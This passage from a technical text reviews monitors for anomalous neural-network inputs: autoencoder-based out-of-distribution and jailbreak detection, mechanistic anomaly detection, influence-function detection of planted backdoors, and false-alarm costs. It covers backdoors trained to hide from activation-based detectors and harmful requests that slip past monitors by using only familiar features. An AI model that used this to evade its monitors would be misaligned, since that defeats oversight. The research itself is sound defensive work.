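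Jailbreaks were even harder to detect. In Llama 3.1 8B, a detector based on the number of extra active features flagged 67% of successful jailbreaks and 32% of failed ones. This comparison doesn't include ordinary requests, so it doesn't give a false-alarm rate for everyday use.

Two studies of image classifiers look only at which features are active, not at reconstruction error. *Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, 2026) compares the relative strengths of an image's features with the average pattern for the class the network predicts. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the method missed 25% of images very unlike the training data and 65% of those more similar to it.

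Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, make a similar comparison at several layers and average the results. Using several layers helps because the features of blurred or otherwise damaged photographs stood out in the middle layers but overlapped with those of normal photographs in the last layer. At the same 95% setting, the method missed only 3.5% of handwritten digits, which look nothing like the training photographs. It missed 84% of the hardest collection, compared with 82% for Oh and colleagues' method.

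### Mechanistic anomaly detection

An input can look ordinary and still activate an unusual mechanism. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Paul Christiano proposed in 2022, tries to flag inputs on which a network produces its output through a different mechanism from the ones it uses on trusted inputs. It doesn't require an explanation of either mechanism. The method suits decompositions well because a decomposition built on trusted inputs probably omits mechanisms those inputs never used.

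In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested many anomaly detectors on two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule when the name came from another, such as Bob. All the detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with four names from Alice's group. The test used hard questions with 12 new names from each group. Some detectors could also learn from these test prompts, without being told which were anomalous.

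Each score below is the chance that a detector rates a random Bob-type prompt as more anomalous than a random Alice-type one, averaged over all the detectors. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Questions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

No detector worked on every model and task. The population result is hard to interpret because the correct answers shifted from "true" on easy questions to "false" on hard ones. On the sentiment questions, which had no such extreme shift, the average detector did no better than chance, even though both models had learned the faulty rule.

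Sparse autoencoder features added little to anomaly detection. On Llama, counting the features that had never been active on trusted prompts scored an average of 0.737, compared with 0.741 for a standard measure of distance between raw activations. The two detectors' scores across tasks had a correlation of 0.99, so using both would probably catch few extra anomalies.

Some of the successes may have come from detecting names instead of mechanisms. In an earlier version of the test, every normal prompt used the name Alice and every anomalous one used Bob. Adding more names lowered the scores on most tasks, often by a lot.

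### Testing which inputs depend on the same weights

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid activations altogether. Their method is based on influence functions, which measure how far a network's behaviour on two inputs depends on the same weights:

1. Make a long series of small random changes to the weights, staying close to the trained values.
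2. After each change, record the loss on every trusted input and on the new input. The network's original answer counts as correct, so the new input needs no label.
3. Calculate how strongly the new input's losses correlate with those of the trusted inputs. Flag the input if the average correlation is low.

The network with the dormant unit shows why this could work. On the trusted input $a=1$, $b=0$, $t=0$, the output depends only on the weight that multiplies the first $a$. When all three inputs are 1, the output also depends on the weights inside the bracket, and the factor of 10 magnifies the effect of any change to them. If every weight varies slightly and independently, the outputs for these two inputs have a correlation of only about 0.05.

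Keenan and colleagues planted backdoors in a language model with 2 billion parameters. A score of 1 means the method ranked every triggered prompt above every ordinary one.

| Trigger | Best of four activation-based detectors | Influence method |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A biography showing that the user is a software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| A fixed tag, with the model trained to hide it from an activation-based detector | 0.910 | 1.000 |

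The biography result is the most encouraging evidence that the method could detect natural failures, because that trigger depends on meaning rather than a fixed string. The method also separated Alice from Bob perfectly on addition. But addition was already one of the easier tasks for other detectors, and the test left out the change from easy to hard questions, so the sentiment task would have been more informative.

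Rare triggers were much harder to detect in image classifiers. Keenan and colleagues used a score that is 0.5 with no defence and 1 with a perfect defence against a backdoor that always works. When 5% of the training images contained the trigger, their best method for checking images one at a time scored 0.93, and the best rival scored 0.83. When only 0.1% contained it, the scores were 0.63 and 0.59. Part of this drop may occur because a backdoor learned from few examples works less often, which leaves less for any defence to prevent. The scores also use the threshold that performed best on the test, which nobody could know in advance.

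Keenan and colleagues suggest choosing a threshold that flags a fixed share of trusted inputs, such as 5%. Their language experiments compared each prompt with 313 trusted ones, so a 1% threshold would depend on the three most extreme trusted prompts. The trusted inputs must also not activate the hidden mechanism. In one image test, adding the trigger to 5% of the trusted images lowered the detection score from 0.984 to 0.931.

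### False alarms and familiar parts

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that detectors based on a network's features can't avoid some errors, because they measure whether an input produces unusual features rather than whether it comes from an unfamiliar source. A monitor that checks a decomposition by looking for unfamiliar inputs has a similar problem. It can flag inputs on which the decomposition holds and miss familiar-looking inputs on which it fails.

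The food photographs illustrate the first error. They were unfamiliar to the autoencoder, but its features were still useful, so the alarm was unnecessary. With a language model, a new slang term, a new programming library or a user who makes many typos would cause the same problem. Adding such inputs to the trusted set would reduce these alarms, provided someone first checks that the decomposition holds on them.

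The second error is more dangerous. Oh and colleagues found that when a classifier mistook unfamiliar photographs for plant pots, its usual plant-pot features were active, but more weakly. An input that activated them at full strength would be even harder to flag. A harmful request can likewise consist entirely of common features, such as "chemistry", "instructions" and "household products", and be dangerous only because they occur together.

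In the earlier example of three features at 120 degrees to one another, the activation vector is zero when all three are present. An autoencoder can output zero without activating any features, so the reconstruction error is zero and no feature looks unusual. No signal computed from that layer alone can distinguish this input from one with none of the three features.

### One critical input in a million

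Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when critical inputs are rare. If a share $p$ of inputs is critical, and the monitor flags a share $d$ of critical inputs and a share $f$ of the others, then

$$\Pr(\text{critical}\mid\text{flagged})=\frac{dp}{dp+f(1-p)}.$$

Suppose one input in a million is critical, and the monitor detects 90% of critical inputs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. For every million inputs, it catches an average of 0.9 critical ones and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so about one alarm in 11,000 is correct.

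The monitor is still useful. Reviewing 10,000 random inputs would find an average of 0.01 critical ones, so a flagged input is about 90 times as likely to be critical as a random one. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, as with the coding assistant in the first section, the same monitor would catch 90 dangerous requests per million, and about one flag in 112 would be correct.

Improving detection hardly changes these proportions. If the monitor caught every critical input, one flag in about 10,000 would be correct instead of one in 11,000. For one flag in 100 to be correct at 90% detection, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%. Confirming a rate that low would require testing the monitor on more than 30,000 trusted inputs with no false alarms.

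### What a review costs

The best threshold depends on how much a review costs and how much harm a missed input would do. Suresh and colleagues measured the detection and false-alarm rates in the next table on heavily misspelled stories. The other columns assume that one input in a million is critical, that critical inputs are as easy to detect as those stories, and that a person reviews each flagged input for $5.

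| Threshold, in standard deviations above the mean | Detection | False alarms | Reviews per million inputs | Cost of reviews | Cost per additional catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 88.6% | 0.2% | 2,000 | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| 2.5 | 98.2% | 0.9% | 9,000 | $45,000 | $365,000 |
| 2.0 | 99.8% | 2.3% | 23,000 | $115,000 | $4.4 million |

The last column compares each threshold with the one above it, and the first threshold with using no monitor. Lowering the threshold from 3.0 to 2.5, for example, costs another $35,000 and catches another 0.096 critical inputs on average. The best of these thresholds is 3.0 if a missed critical input does $100,000 of damage, 2.5 if it does $1 million, and 2.0 if it does $10 million. A threshold of 2.0 had the highest overall accuracy on Suresh and colleagues' test, but that test contained equal numbers of clean and misspelled texts.

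If an automatic analysis could do each review for one cent, all the costs would be 500 times lower, and a threshold of 2.0 would be worthwhile for any harm above about $9,000. But the cost per catch doubles if reviewers miss half of the critical inputs they see, perhaps because almost everything they read is harmless.

The acceptable false-alarm rate also depends on the fallback. If the system refuses every flagged request, a 1% rate turns away 10,000 of every million harmless requests. If the system instead switches to a slower model that developers trust more, the same rate may be acceptable.

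Keenan and colleagues suggest combining an activation-based monitor that takes little compute with their own, much slower method. On a model with 8 billion parameters, their method takes about 26 seconds per input on one high-end chip, or roughly 300 days for a million inputs. Checking only 10,000 inputs flagged by the monitor would take three days. If this second check also detected 90% of critical inputs with a 1% false-alarm rate, and its errors were independent of the monitor's, about 100 false alarms would remain and the average number of critical inputs caught would fall from 0.9 to 0.81. About one in 124 of the remaining flags would be correct.

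Nobody has yet measured how independent the two detectors' errors are. If both tend to flag the same harmless inputs, far more than 100 false alarms will remain. The second detector can't catch inputs the first one missed, so the first detector's threshold should be low enough to flag inputs that look only slightly unusual.
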